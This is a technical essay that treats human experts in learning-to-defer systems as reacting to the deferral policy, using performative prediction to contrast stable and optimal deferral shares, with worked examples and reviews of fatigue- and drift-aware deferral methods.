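# Performative prediction as a model of experts reacting to deferral policies

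## Deferral systems and the assumption of a fixed expert

A deferral system divides cases between a machine-learning model and a human expert. A hospital might let software report the clear chest X-rays and pass the doubtful ones to a radiologist; fraud teams and content moderators can work the same way. The rule that divides the cases is called the deferral policy, and training a model together with such a rule is called learning to defer. Developers normally fit the policy to records of the expert's past answers, so they implicitly assume that the expert will keep answering the same way. But the policy determines how many cases the expert sees and what kind, and either could change how well the expert handles them.

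Two bodies of theory are relevant to an expert who reacts to a deferral policy. Performative prediction studies models that change the data their developers later train them on. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a policy and a follower then does whatever serves the follower best, which is one way to think about an expert deciding how hard to work. Both differ from the ordinary theory of deferral, in which the expert does not react.

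### From rejecting cases to deferring them

Classifiers that can decline to answer date back to C. K. Chow's 1957 work. In that setting, abstaining incurs a constant loss $c$, regardless of who handles the rejected case or how well, and the classifier should answer only when its confidence is at least $1-c$.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced the constant with the actual loss of whoever decides next. Their example is a melanoma detector that does badly on non-pigmented melanoma. A reject-option classifier would pass those cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the system does better when the model answers despite its uncertainty. The model should also hand over cases it usually gets right if the doctor gets them right more often. Madras and colleagues also proved that the two approaches are equivalent when the decision-maker has the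 same loss on every example, so rejection is a special case of deferral.

### The loss and the best rule

Take the detection of pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, from a chest film. Write $x$ for the film and $y$ for the true diagnosis. A classifier $h$ gives the model's diagnosis $h(x)$. A rule $r$ gives 0 if the model keeps the film and 1 if the film goes to the radiologist, whose answer is $m$. The radiologist may know things that are not in $x$, such as the patient's history. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, scored the whole arrangement by its error rate,

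$$L_{0\text{-}1}(h,r)=P\big(\text{model keeps } x,\ h(x)\neq y\big)+P\big(\text{radiologist gets } x,\ m\neq y\big).$$

Each film counts one error if whoever decided it was wrong. (A developer can add a charge for the radiologist's time; the analysis barely changes.)

The best rule follows from looking at one film at a time. If the model keeps film $x$, the best it can do is name the most probable diagnosis, and its chance of being right is $\max_y P(y\mid x)$. If the radiologist gets the film, the chance is $P(m=y\mid x)$. So the Bayes-optimal rule, the best rule available to someone who knew these probabilities exactly, is

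$$r^*(x)=1 \quad\text{if and only if}\quad P(m=y\mid x)\;\geq\;\max_y P(y\mid x).$$

Suppose the model is right on 80% of films showing a certain ambiguous shadow. The system should defer all of these films to a radiologist who is right on 85% of them, but none to one who is right on 75%.

Many hospitals could not send their radiologists every film that the radiologists would read even slightly better than a model. *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2021) caps the deferral share, the fraction of cases that goes to the expert. The best policy under the cap still compares the model's expected loss with the human's on each case, but it defers only when the model's loss exceeds the human's by more than a threshold, which depends on the cap.

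### Making the rule trainable

Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, and gradient descent can't minimize the error rate above directly, because the error on each example is either 0 or 1 and so provides no useful gradient. The usual remedy is to train on a surrogate loss, a smooth function whose minimizer also minimizes the error rate.

Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats "defer" as one more label. With $K$ possible diagnoses, the network produces $K+1$ scores, and a softmax turns them into positive numbers $p_1,\dots,p_K,p_\perp$ that sum to one, with $p_\perp$ belonging to deferral. The loss on one training film is

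$$-\log p_y(x)\;-\;\mathbb{I}[m=y]\,\log p_\perp(x).$$

Here $\mathbb{I}[m=y]$ equals 1 if the radiologist was right and 0 if not. The first term rewards the network for a high score on the true diagnosis. The second rewards a high score on deferral, but only on films the radiologist got right. On the other films the second term is zero, which leaves the ordinary cross-entropy loss of a classifier. Because the scores share a fixed total, a higher score on deferral leaves less of that total for the true diagnosis.

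Averaged over many films that look like $x$, the loss gives diagnosis $i$ weight $P(y=i\mid x)$ and deferral weight $P(m=y\mid x)$. These weights add up to $1+P(m=y\mid x)$, and the loss is lowest when each score $p$ equals its weight divided by that sum. For the ambiguous shadow and the 85% radiologist, the model's leading diagnosis gets $0.80/1.85\approx 0.43$ and deferral gets $0.85/1.85\approx 0.46$, so the film goes to the radiologist. Every score has the same denominator, so picking the largest score reproduces the optimal rule, which is why the surrogate is called consistent.

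Consistency matters in practice. On the CIFAR-10 image benchmark, Mozannar and Sontag found that a model trained with an inconsistent loss adapted from Madras and colleagues learned never to defer, because the classifier's training loss went to zero while the expert's stayed constant. However, the consistency guarantee assumes a model flexible enough to represent the best rule. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) describes an example from Long and Servedio in which, with linear classifiers, a consistent loss leaves a positive error that an inconsistent loss reduces to zero. The survey also describes Verma and Nalisnick's one-vs-all surrogate, another consistent loss for the single-expert setting.

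### Where the fixed expert enters

The trained rule depends on the expert only through $P(m=y\mid x)$. Mozannar and Sontag estimate this quantity from triples $(x_i,y_i,m_i)$ of a film, its true diagnosis, and the expert's answer. The theory assumes that the expert's answers in deployment come from the same distribution. Madras and colleagues make this assumption explicit, calling the decision-maker's function "a fixed, unknown black-box". *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* (2020) lists a fixed human "who does not learn" as one of the two assumptions that characterise learning to defer. The same assumption is standard when there are several experts. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), which sets out to relax it, describes the standard setting as a fixed pool of experts, each a mapping from inputs to labels.

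The derivation of the optimal rule used the assumption implicitly. It compared the model and the radiologist on film $x$ and ignored all other films, which is valid only if her accuracy on $x$ does not depend on which other films she is sent.

Experiments on deferral often also assume a fixed expert without saying so. Mozannar and Sontag tested their method on CheXpert, a collection of over 224,000 chest radiographs, with a simulated radiologist. In one version, the simulated radiologist was always right on films of patients with support devices and right 70% of the time on the rest. They then varied the share of films that the model handles from none to all and plotted the combined system's performance. The simulated radiologist's two accuracies stayed the same however many films it read.

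*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a deferral system for breast cancer and tuberculosis screening that was trained on data from real readers. CoDoC leaves the diagnostic model unchanged and trains only a small deferral model on top of it. Each training record holds the diagnostic model's confidence score, the confirmed diagnosis, and the result of the clinical reading. For UK mammography, the training subset had 12,169 such cases, 243 of them cancers. On a separate test set of mammograms from 2012 to 2015, deferring to a single reader raised specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared) from 93.9% for the model alone to 96.5%, with 0.15 human reads per case.

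That is a strong retrospective result, but the human answers in it are historical and come from a programme in which two readers interpret every mammogram. The 96.5% therefore applies to a reader who sees about one mammogram in seven and reads it exactly as she would have when she saw all of them. She might read it the same way, or she might do better with more time per mammogram, but we can't tell which from records made before the system existed.

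The assumption of a fixed expert matters more when the candidate policies differ more, and they can differ widely. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, compared two deferral algorithms for pleural effusion that both reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and sensitivity) of 0.96. One deferred 36% of patients and the other 69%. If the expert is fixed, this difference affects only how much expert time is used. If accuracy depends on workload, it would also affect how accurate the radiologist is.

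### Fixed, drifting and reacting experts

An expert's accuracy can vary in several ways, most of which do not create a feedback loop. To tell them apart, we can hold the film fixed and ask what could change the radiologist's chance of reading it correctly. A policy that sends her only hard films will lower her average accuracy even if she reads each film exactly as before. Only the mix of cases has changed, and the standard theory handles that.

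A fixed expert's probability of being correct on a given input, $P(m=y\mid x)$, does not change over time. One example is a vendor's diagnostic program that nobody updates. If the program is right on 85% of the ambiguous shadows, the policy defers those cases to it. Its accuracy on them in next year's records is again 85%, apart from sampling noise, and refitting produces the same policy.

A drifting expert changes for reasons unrelated to the policy. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms in which specificity fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. They replace $P(m\mid x)$ with a distribution $P_t(m\mid x)$ that depends on the time step $t$, and the optimal rule makes the same comparison as before, but separately at each $t$. Suppose the radiologist is right on 85% of the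 ambiguous shadows at eight o'clock and 75% at eleven. A good policy defers these cases to the radiologist at eight and leaves them to the model at eleven. Adopting that policy doesn't affect how the radiologist's accuracy changes over the morning, so once the developers have learned the daily pattern, another refit finds the same pattern.

Whether a radiologist's fatigue counts as drift depends on what causes it. In the simulations of Mou and colleagues, accuracy depends only on the time step, and the steps pass at the same rate whether the system defers a case or keeps it. A simulated radiologist who gets every film therefore tires as fast as one who gets one in ten. If reading films is what tires her, the number of cases the policy defers to her determines how fast she tires.

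She is then a reacting expert: her accuracy on the same film depends on the policy in force. Where only the amount of work matters, one can write her accuracy as $a(q)$, with $q$ for the deferral share. Suppose she read the ambiguous films at leisure in a study before deployment and was right on 85%. The model manages 80%, so the policy sends her all of them. The extra load brings her down to 75%. Developers who now re-estimate her accuracy find 75%, which is below 80%, and the new policy keeps the films with the model. Her load drops, and with it the reason for the 75%. Neither estimate contained a mistake. Each described the radiologist correctly under the policy that was running when she produced the data, and each led to a policy under which the description stopped being true. (These numbers are invented too, and the response could run the other way, if a radiologist who rarely sees an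 effusion loses practice.)

### The retraining cycle

This kind of loop requires someone to refit the policy, and there are good reasons to do so. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) describes online fraud detection, where a model clears or blocks most purchases and human analysts review a small share, perhaps 5%. Fraudsters change tactics in response to the system, so a policy fitted to last year's fraud gradually becomes less effective and the team has to update it.

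The team deploys a policy and logs the results. For a deferred purchase, the log records the analyst's answer and, if it becomes known, the correct answer. After weeks or months, the team refits the model and the deferral rule on the newer data, deploys the new version, and starts logging again.

The middle step is difficult because the standard loss requires an analyst's answer for every training case, and purchases that the model kept have none. Leitão and colleagues conclude that a team cannot reuse the framework to update a running deferral system from its own logs. One option is imputation, in which a second model predicts when the expert errs and supplies the missing data. Mozannar and Sontag tried this on CIFAR-10, using human answers for half of the test images to impute the expert's errors on the training set. They reached 96.29% system accuracy, against 95.09% for a method that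 compares confidence scores, but they had chosen the half with human answers at random. A deployed system defers the cases on which the model is unsure, so Leitão and colleagues object that the analysts' logged answers are an unrepresentative sample and that there is little basis for extending them to the other cases. Another option is a new annotation study, in which analysts label cases that the system would never have sent them. This corrects the sampling problem at extra cost, but analysts in a study are not working under the deployed policy.

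If the expert were fixed, missing answers would be the main obstacle, and a team that overcame it would estimate the expert better with every round. An expert who reacts to the policy adds a problem that more data does not solve, because each refit chooses the next policy using answers given under the previous one. Leitão and colleagues come close to this point. They cite performative prediction for systems that influence their environment, and they note separately that decision-makers may change as they learn or update their beliefs, but they model neither effect. Performative prediction formalizes this cycle of refitting as repeated risk minimization, in which every round picks the best policy for the data that the last policy produced.

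## Deferral written as a performative prediction problem

A bank that predicts a high risk of default charges the applicant a high interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such a prediction performative because acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. Even if the bank's model fits past borrowers perfectly, the bank may still misjudge the next one, because the past borrowers paid different rates.

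Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, recount that the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasts with enough authority would invalidate themselves, because people act on them. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and also Simon, showed that if the outcome, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is a continuous function $R$ of the published forecast, then at least one forecast satisfies $\hat y=R(\hat y)$ and so remains correct after people react to it. An estimate of an expert's accuracy is a forecast of this sort, since developers act on it by sending her more or fewer cases.

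### Stable and optimal models

Ordinary supervised learning looks for model parameters $\theta$ that minimize an average loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ over data points $z$ from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace that distribution with a distribution map $D(\theta)$, which gives the distribution of the data that arises once the developer has deployed $\theta$. The average loss of a model on the data it brings about is its performative risk,

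$$PR(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

Here $\theta$ appears twice, once in the loss and once in the distribution. A performatively optimal model minimizes the whole expression:

$$\theta_{PO}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

A performatively stable model only has to be the best one for the data it has already produced. The distribution stays put while $\theta$ varies:

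$$\theta_{PS}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_{PS})}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

Repeated risk minimization is the retraining cycle written as a formula. In round $t+1$ the developer finds the best model for the data produced under the model of round $t$:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

A stable model is one that this procedure returns unchanged. Whether the rounds ever reach one depends partly on the map's sensitivity, the smallest $\varepsilon$ for which

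$$W_1\big(D(\theta),D(\theta')\big)\le\varepsilon\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert_2$$

holds for every pair of models. $W_1$ is the earth mover's distance, which measures how far one has to shift probability, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. With $\varepsilon=0$ the data never move, and the theory reduces to ordinary supervised learning.

Stable and optimal models can differ even in simple problems. In one example from Perdomo and colleagues, a feature $x$ is either $+1$ or $-1$ and the model predicts heads with probability $\tfrac12+\theta x$. The coin then lands heads with probability $\tfrac12+\mu x+\varepsilon\theta x$, so a higher predicted probability of heads makes heads more likely. Under squared loss, the stable model has $\theta=\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimal one has $\theta=\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. With $\mu=0.2$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the stable model has $\theta\approx0.22$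 and its predictions exactly match the resulting probabilities. The optimal model has $\theta=0.25$. For $x=1$ it predicts heads with probability 75% when the true probability is 72.5%, but its loss is lower because its more extreme predictions make the coin less random.

### What moves when the deferral policy changes

No published paper seems to have fully adapted these definitions to learned deferral. The adaptation below is this report's own, and no reviewer has checked it.

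The deployed object is now a deferral system: a classifier $h$ and a rule $r$ that sends each case to the model or the expert. A data point is a triple $(x,y,m)$ of a case, its true label and the expert's answer. Mozannar and Sontag draw $m$ from a distribution that depends on $x$ and $y$ only. The translation lets that distribution depend on the rule in force as well, and leaves everything else alone:

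$$D(r)=P(x,y)\,P_r(m\mid x,y).$$

The subscript $r$ is the whole difference from the standard theory, and it stands where Mou and colleagues put the time of day.

The assumption that $x$ and $y$ stay fixed doesn't hold everywhere. In lending, both can change. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that customers may change their payment patterns to get a better score from the bank's model, and that the interest rate affects who defaults. The assumption does hold for a chest X-ray, because neither the image nor whether the patient has fluid around the lungs depends on who reads it. It fails in fraud detection if fraudsters adapt to the policy, and wherever the recorded "true" label is itself an expert's decision.

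The performative risk of a deferral system is its error rate with the expert performing as she does under that system:

$$PR(h,r)=P\big(\text{model keeps } x,\ h(x)\neq y\big)+P_r\big(\text{expert gets } x,\ m\neq y\big).$$

Team accuracy is one minus this. The performatively optimal policy has the lowest value of $PR$. For a stable policy, take the Bayes-optimal rule of the standard theory and require it to hold on the policy's own data:

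$$r(x)=1\quad\text{if and only if}\quad P_r(m=y\mid x)\ \geq\ \max_y P(y\mid x).$$

Now $r$ is on both sides. In repeated risk minimization the rule on the left is the new one and the subscript on the right refers to the old one. (This supposes that each refit learns the expert's accuracy even on the kinds of case that the model kept.)

The translation also carries over an assumption that is doubtful for people. In the basic theory, the distribution map has no memory, so deploying the same model at two different times must give the same data. A radiologist's accuracy at a deferral share of 50% must therefore always be the same, whether she read 10% of the films last year or 90%. The model can't represent fatigue that accumulates over months or skill that she has lost and must relearn. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note many proposed extensions of the basic framework, and Kehrenberg and colleagues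 discuss a version with memory.

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) studies a popular simplification in which the model affects only the label, and affects each individual's label only through the prediction for that individual. Once we know a bank's prediction for an applicant, for example, the rest of the model gives no further information about her outcome. Deferral also changes only one component of the data, but the simplification doesn't hold. A tired radiologist's answer on one film depends on how many other films the policy sent her, so knowing what the policy did with that film is not enough to predict her answer.

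### Papers that come close

A 2022 Feedzai poster on the work of Leitão and colleagues notes that human behaviour may change "in response to the new assignment system", but does not model the change.

*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that decides whether to ask a human about a case and, if so, what to show her, such as the model's confidence score. The distribution of her answers depends on what she sees, while the distribution of cases stays fixed. The paper calls this dependence "reminiscent of performative prediction". The setup is very close to the translation above, but her answer depends on the signal shown with the current case, not on how many other cases she receives. The method also learns from recorded interactions and then chooses a policy without retraining, so the question of a stable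 point doesn't arise.

*A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) adapts performative prediction to people who work with a model, with retraining as a central part of the set-up. The true answer stays constant, but the quality of the human answers can change from one deployment to the next. The set-up doesn't include deferral, though. The human gets the model's advice on every problem, and the firm trains its next model on the human's answers because it can't observe the truth.

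Other work on deferral drops the assumption that the expert, or the penalty for consulting one, is fixed, but does not use a performative framework. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which human performance varies with workload. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), a system learns its deferral policy online from feedback that its own deferrals generate. It uses this feedback to learn how accurate the language model is at each level of confidence. Because review capacity is limited, the penalty for deferring depends on the state of the queue. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that $P_r(m\mid x,y)$ can depend on $r$. In that study, 226 people classified galaxy images, and their accuracy on the majority class was lower when the deferred set was heavily imbalanced.

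### A worked example

An example with invented numbers makes it possible to calculate what the fixed-expert assumption costs. The classifier never changes; only the deferral rule does. The model's confidence is calibrated, so it is right on 70% of the cases to which it assigns 70% confidence, and confidence is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. The expert is equally accurate on every case, but her accuracy falls as her share of the cases rises:

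$$a(q)=0.95-0.3q.$$

She loses three percentage points for every extra ten points of deferral share. The linear relationship and its slope are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

The developers measure her accuracy, obtain some number $\hat a$, and defer every case on which the model's confidence is below it. Confidence covers a range of length 0.5, so the share below $\hat a$ is $(\hat a-0.5)/0.5$, or

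$$q=2\hat a-1.$$

Turned around, a policy with share $q$ has its threshold at confidence $(1+q)/2$. The model keeps the cases above the threshold. Confidence has density 2 on its range, so these cases contribute

$$\int_{(1+q)/2}^{1}2c\,dc=1-\frac{(1+q)^2}{4}$$

to team accuracy. The expert contributes her share times her accuracy, and the total is

$$T(q)=q\,a(q)+1-\frac{(1+q)^2}{4}=0.75+0.45q-0.55q^2.$$

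At $q=0$ the model works alone and gets 75%. At $q=1$ the expert handles everything and gets 65%.

Suppose the developers measured the expert's accuracy in an annotation study, where she worked without hurry or a queue. They found $\hat a=0.95$, which is correct for those conditions. The first policy therefore defers $2\times0.95-1=90\%$ of cases. If her accuracy stayed at 95%, she would contribute $0.9\times0.95=0.855$ to the team's accuracy and the model would contribute $1-0.9025=0.0975$, so the developers forecast a team accuracy of 95.3%.

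Once the policy is in use, her accuracy is $0.95-0.3\times0.9=68\%$. She contributes 0.612 to the team's accuracy and the model still contributes 0.0975, for a total of 71.0%, which is below the 75% the model would have achieved alone. On the cases she took over, the model's confidence runs from 50% to 95% and averages 72.5%, so the hospital has replaced predictions that are right 72.5% of the time with an expert's, which are right 68% of the time.

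Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split performative risk in a way that isolates the mistake. Write $\text{Risk}(\theta,D)$ for the average loss of model $\theta$ on distribution $D$, and let $\phi$ stand for whatever was in force when the developers collected their data. Then

$$PR(\theta)=\text{Risk}(\theta,D(\phi))+\Big[\text{Risk}(\theta,D(\theta))-\text{Risk}(\theta,D(\phi))\Big].$$

They use "learning" for reducing the first term and "steering" for reducing the bracket, where the new model shifts the data to a distribution with lower loss. A forecast that treats the expert as fixed includes only the first term. In the example, the bracket equals $q\,(\hat a-a(q))$, the share deferred times the fall in the expert's accuracy. This is $0.9\times0.27$, or 24.3 percentage points of extra error.

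The forecast can also be too low. Suppose the developers had used records from before deployment, when the expert handled every case. They would have measured her accuracy at 65%, deferred 30% of cases and forecast a team accuracy of 77.3%. With so few cases, her accuracy would rise to 86%, and the team would reach 83.6%. Assuming that the expert is fixed can therefore lead to a disastrous first policy or a rather good one, even with accurate data, depending on how busy she was when the data were collected.

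### Why the stable policy is not the best one

A stable policy needs an accuracy estimate that comes true once the developers act on it. An estimate $\hat a$ leads to a share of $2\hat a-1$, which leads to an accuracy of

$$R(\hat a)=0.95-0.3(2\hat a-1)=1.25-0.6\hat a.$$

This is the response function of Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon with an expert in place of an economy. Setting $\hat a=1.25-0.6\hat a$ gives $\hat a=0.78125$. The stable policy defers 56.3% of cases. The expert is right on 78.1% of those, and the team is right on 82.9% of all cases, exactly as forecast.

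The optimal policy maximizes $T(q)$. Its derivative is $0.45-1.1q$, which is zero at $q\approx0.409$. At this $q$, the expert is right on 82.7% of her cases and the team is right on 84.2% of all cases.

| Policy | Deferral share | Expert's accuracy in use | Forecast team accuracy | Realised team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0% | – | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Fitted to the annotation study | 90.0% | 68.0% | 95.3% | 71.0% |
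| Fitted to records of an expert who handled every case | 30.0% | 86.0% | 77.3% | 83.6% |
| Stable | 56.3% | 78.1% | 82.9% | 82.9% |
| Optimal | 40.9% | 82.7% | – | 84.2% |

To see where the difference comes from, raise the deferral share slightly and keep track of which cases gain or lose:

$$T'(q)=\underbrace{a(q)-\frac{1+q}{2}}_{\text{cases newly deferred}}+\underbrace{q\,a'(q)}_{\text{cases already deferred}}.$$

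The first term is the change in accuracy on the newly deferred cases, which pass from a model with confidence $(1+q)/2$ to an expert with accuracy $a(q)$. The second is the loss from her becoming slightly less accurate on the cases already deferred to her. A refit treats her measured accuracy as a constant, so it accounts for only the first term and leaves the policy unchanged when that term is zero. At this stable policy, the second term is $-0.3\times0.5625\approx-0.17$, so lowering the deferral rate by one percentage point would raise team accuracy by about 0.17 percentage points.

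At the optimum the two terms cancel. The model defers only when its confidence is below 70.5%, although the expert is right 82.7% of the time, so it keeps some cases that she would read more accurately. The gap of 12.3 points equals the harm that each extra deferral does to her accuracy on the other deferred cases. Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez's policies for a limited deferral share have the same form, since they defer a case only if the expert beats the model by a certain margin. A cap of 40.9% on the share of cases deferred would produce the optimal policy here. It would protect her accuracy, even if her time cost nothing.

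If practice made the expert better, $a'(q)$ would be positive and an interior optimum would have more deferral than the stable policy, as in the coin example.

The change in team accuracy from the stable policy to the optimal one can be split into learning and steering. The learning part is a loss of 0.6 points, calculated with the expert's accuracy held at 78.1%, so the move looks like a mistake on the stable policy's data. The steering part is a gain of 1.9 points from her improvement to 82.7%.

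Perdomo and colleagues prove a general limit on the distance between stable and optimal policies. Suppose the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the data, and curves upward in $\theta$ with strength at least $\gamma$ (strong convexity). Then every stable point lies within $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$ of every optimum. If the expert's answer is coded 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the example has $\varepsilon=0.3$ and, after averaging over the cases, $L=1$ and $\gamma=0.5$. The limit is then 1.2, which is uninformative because the share must lie between 0 and 1. The actual distance is 0.15.

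Developers would have trouble discovering any of this from their logs. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that checking whether a model is stable requires only the data it produced, whereas checking whether it is optimal requires knowing how every other model would do on the data that model would produce. At the stable policy, the logs show an expert who is right 78.1% of the time and a threshold at 78.1%, and last quarter's forecast matched the result. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason. The optimal policy would look worse to the people running it, because their logs would show an expert with 82.7% accuracy and a model that keeps cases at 71% confidence, which looks like a bug. If they corrected it, the new policy would defer 65.5% of cases, with a forecast of 85.7% and a result of 80.9%.

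Finding the optimum takes some knowledge of $a(q)$ at shares other than the current one. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, described what is in effect a search for the performatively optimal policy, before performative prediction existed. They fix the budget of human effort at an average of $c$ units per case. If humans handle only a fraction $\beta$ of the cases, each of those can receive $c/\beta$ units, so human error on case $x$ is a function $f(x,c/\beta)$ of the share. For each share, they rank the cases by how much worse the human would do than the algorithm, automate those at the top, and then compare the results across shares.

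They tried it on photographs of the retina, which doctors grade for diabetic eye disease. Doctors alone had an error rate of about 5.5% and the algorithm alone about 4%; the best division of work between them reduced it to roughly 3.5%. Each photograph in their evaluation set had grades from several doctors, so they could estimate the effect of extra effort by treating it as more opinions on the same image. Their data couldn't show whether one doctor with more time per image would improve in the same way.

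## How workload and case mix change an expert's accuracy

The worked example assumed that the expert's accuracy falls in a straight line as her share of the cases rises. Real fatigue probably has another shape, and a policy also changes the mix of cases she sees. Researchers have simulated experts who tire and queues that fill up, and one experiment tested whether real people answer differently when the deferred cases mostly belong to one class. The experts in these studies react without meaning to, unlike an expert who decides how hard to work.

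### Fatigue that builds with every deferred case

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* presents FALCON, a deferral system for an expert who tires as she works. Cases arrive in sessions of 100 or 200. A counter $\rho$ records how many cases in the session have gone to the expert so far. It rises by one when the system defers a case and stays put when the model keeps one. The expert's accuracy depends only on this counter:

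$$w(\rho)=\begin{cases}w_0+(w_{\text{peak}}-w_0)\left(\dfrac{\rho}{\hat\rho L}\right)^2 & \text{if } \rho\le\hat\rho L,\\[2ex] w_{\text{base}}+\dfrac{w_{\text{peak}}-w_{\text{base}}}{1+e^{k(\rho-\bar\rho L)}} & \text{if } \rho>\hat\rho L.\end{cases}$$

An expert's accuracy rises from $w_0$ to its peak over the first $\hat\rho L$ cases of a session of length $L$, then declines along an S-shaped curve towards a floor, $w_{\text{base}}$. The decline is steepest around case $\bar\rho L$, and $k$ sets how abrupt it is. One of the paper's illustrative experts starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and falls towards 70%. In a session of 100 cases, she peaks on the fifth and is about halfway from peak to floor by the 38th. The case count resets to zero before the next session, as if she had slept.

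Averaging the curve $w$ over a session gives a response $a(q)$. If the system sends this expert 20 of the 100 cases, her average accuracy is 97%. It falls to 90% with 50 cases and to 81% with all 100.

We can pair her with the model from the worked example, whose confidence is spread evenly between 50% and 100%. (The paper doesn't make this calculation.) The stable policy defers about 71% of cases, and the team is right on 87.5%. The best policy defers about 52%, and the team is right on 89.0%. Under the best policy, she is right on 90% of her cases overall but on only 76% of the last ones she receives, which matches the model's confidence at the deferral threshold. Her average includes the early cases, which she handled while fresh, so it overstates the benefit of one more deferral, and a refit that uses it defers too many cases.

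FALCON tries to avoid this mistake by optimising over the whole session. It treats deferral as a constrained Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions with a budget. The state is the current image and the counter, the action is to keep or defer the case, and the reward is 1 for a correct decision. The number of deferrals must stay within a set range, and during training a penalty grows whenever the policy leaves it. For example, to have the model handle about 40% of the cases, the developers set the range at 55% to 65% deferred.

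The tests use four image datasets: everyday objects (CIFAR-100), colon tissue (Chaoyang), collagen fibres under a microscope (MiceBone), and photographs that people had labelled with emotions (Flickr10K). The simulated expert labels any image correctly with probability $w(\rho)$ and otherwise gives a random wrong label. The competing methods are four deferral algorithms that assume a fixed expert. Each score is the area under a curve of team accuracy against coverage (the share of cases the model handles), so it averages accuracy over all levels of deferral.

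| Simulated test | FALCON | Best fixed-expert method |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 74.0 | 71.0 |
| Chaoyang | 84.1 | 83.2 |
| Flickr10K | 64.4 | 63.3 |
| MiceBone | 86.1 | 84.6 |
| CIFAR-100, little fatigue | 79.6 | 78.8 |
| CIFAR-100, normal fatigue | 76.9 | 73.1 |
| CIFAR-100, rapid fatigue | 72.4 | 67.4 |

In the last three rows, every method was trained and tested on the same fatigue pattern. FALCON's lead grows from 0.8 points to 5.0 as the expert tires faster, which seems to directly measure how much performance is lost by assuming a fixed expert.

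The simulation doesn't really support that reading. The expert's accuracy depends on how many cases she has had, but not on which cases they were or when they arrived. Her thirtieth case gets accuracy $w(30)$ whatever it shows. Her expected number of correct answers is therefore the same under any two policies that each defer 50 cases, and any difference between the policies has to come from the cases the model keeps. Since the methods are compared at equal coverage, their scores mostly measure how well each one picks images that its model gets right. (The number of deferrals can vary from session to session, but that should matter little.) The gap may widen because the tired expert's errors disturbed the training of the fixed-expert methods, but the paper doesn't test this.

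Knowing about fatigue should help more in choosing how much to defer. When the simulated expert stays fresh, dividing the work between the expert and the model is no better than leaving it all to one of them. When the expert tires at a normal or rapid rate, the team does better at intermediate levels of coverage than either the model or the expert alone.

The paper also reports a test against "real-world" fatigue, using a simulated expert that followed a published curve for radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists' recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 continuous readings. FALCON again beat the other methods. The curve comes from *Time-of-day effects on mammographic film reading performance* (Cowley and Gale, 1997). When someone reads without a break, the hour and the number of films read increase together, so the curve can't show which of them lowers recall.

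### Drift that follows the clock

In EDA-L2D, the system of Mou and colleagues, the expert changes with the time step, regardless of how many cases she has handled, which is the opposite of FALCON's assumption. One version has a separate deferral output for every step. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries information from each case to the next and receives feedback on whether the expert's last checked answer was right.

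Mou and colleagues built simulated experts that follow the accuracy curves of three real CIFAR-10 annotators over 50 steps. A standard deferral system that ignores time reached 90.4%, 91.5% and 93.9% with the three experts, and the recurrent version improved on these by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 points. When they replayed 200 of each annotator's actual answers in the original order, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although 200 answers are too few to distinguish the 0.8-point gain from zero.

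On CheXpert, the simulated radiologist followed a curve from a study of residents whose performance declined over each working day and recovered less towards the end of the week. The measure was AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking of cases. Averaged over 14 findings, it rose from 0.792 to 0.836 with the recurrent version and to 0.837 with the version that has one output per step. Mou and colleagues had amplified the residents' drift to make the methods easier to tell apart, which partly explains the size of the gain.

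EDA-L2D works mainly by learning how the expert's accuracy usually changes over time. When Mou and colleagues withheld all feedback in the CIFAR-10 test, accuracy fell by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the pattern seen in training. Even so, in the case they highlight, where one annotator's accuracy temporarily dropped by 15 percentage points, feedback contributed only 0.58 points.

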